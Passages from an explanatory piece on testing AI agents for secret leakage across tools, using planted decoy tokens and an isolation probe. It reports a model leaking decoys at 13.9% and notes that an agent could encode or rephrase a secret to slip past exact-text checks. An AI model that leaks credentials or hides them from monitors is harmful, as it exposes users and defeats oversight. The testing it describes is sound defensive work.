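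Detailed instructions on what to leave out cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 13.9% to 0.3%, but worked less well with the two other models the researchers tried. Newer models may do better, but the test looked for exact text and would have missed a secret the agent had encoded or rephrased. The company can run a similar test by giving its agent ordinary tasks with the decoys in place, then searching each tool's inputs for decoys that belong to another tool.

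The probe also tries only the routes its author thought of, so it won't find an unknown flaw in the kernel. It can't show whether a tool will abuse access it needs, as the mail server that copied every message did, or what happens if an attacker takes over the orchestrator or the broker. A token missing from the inventory has no decoy, although planting a few extra decoys in home directories and old logs would reveal some of those gaps.

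A passed test covers only the settings in place that day. Adding one folder to a container's configuration can break the separation, as the calendar server showed. The company should therefore repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool, upgrades a development kit or changes a container's settings. Once the probe exists, a script can repeat the drill every night.
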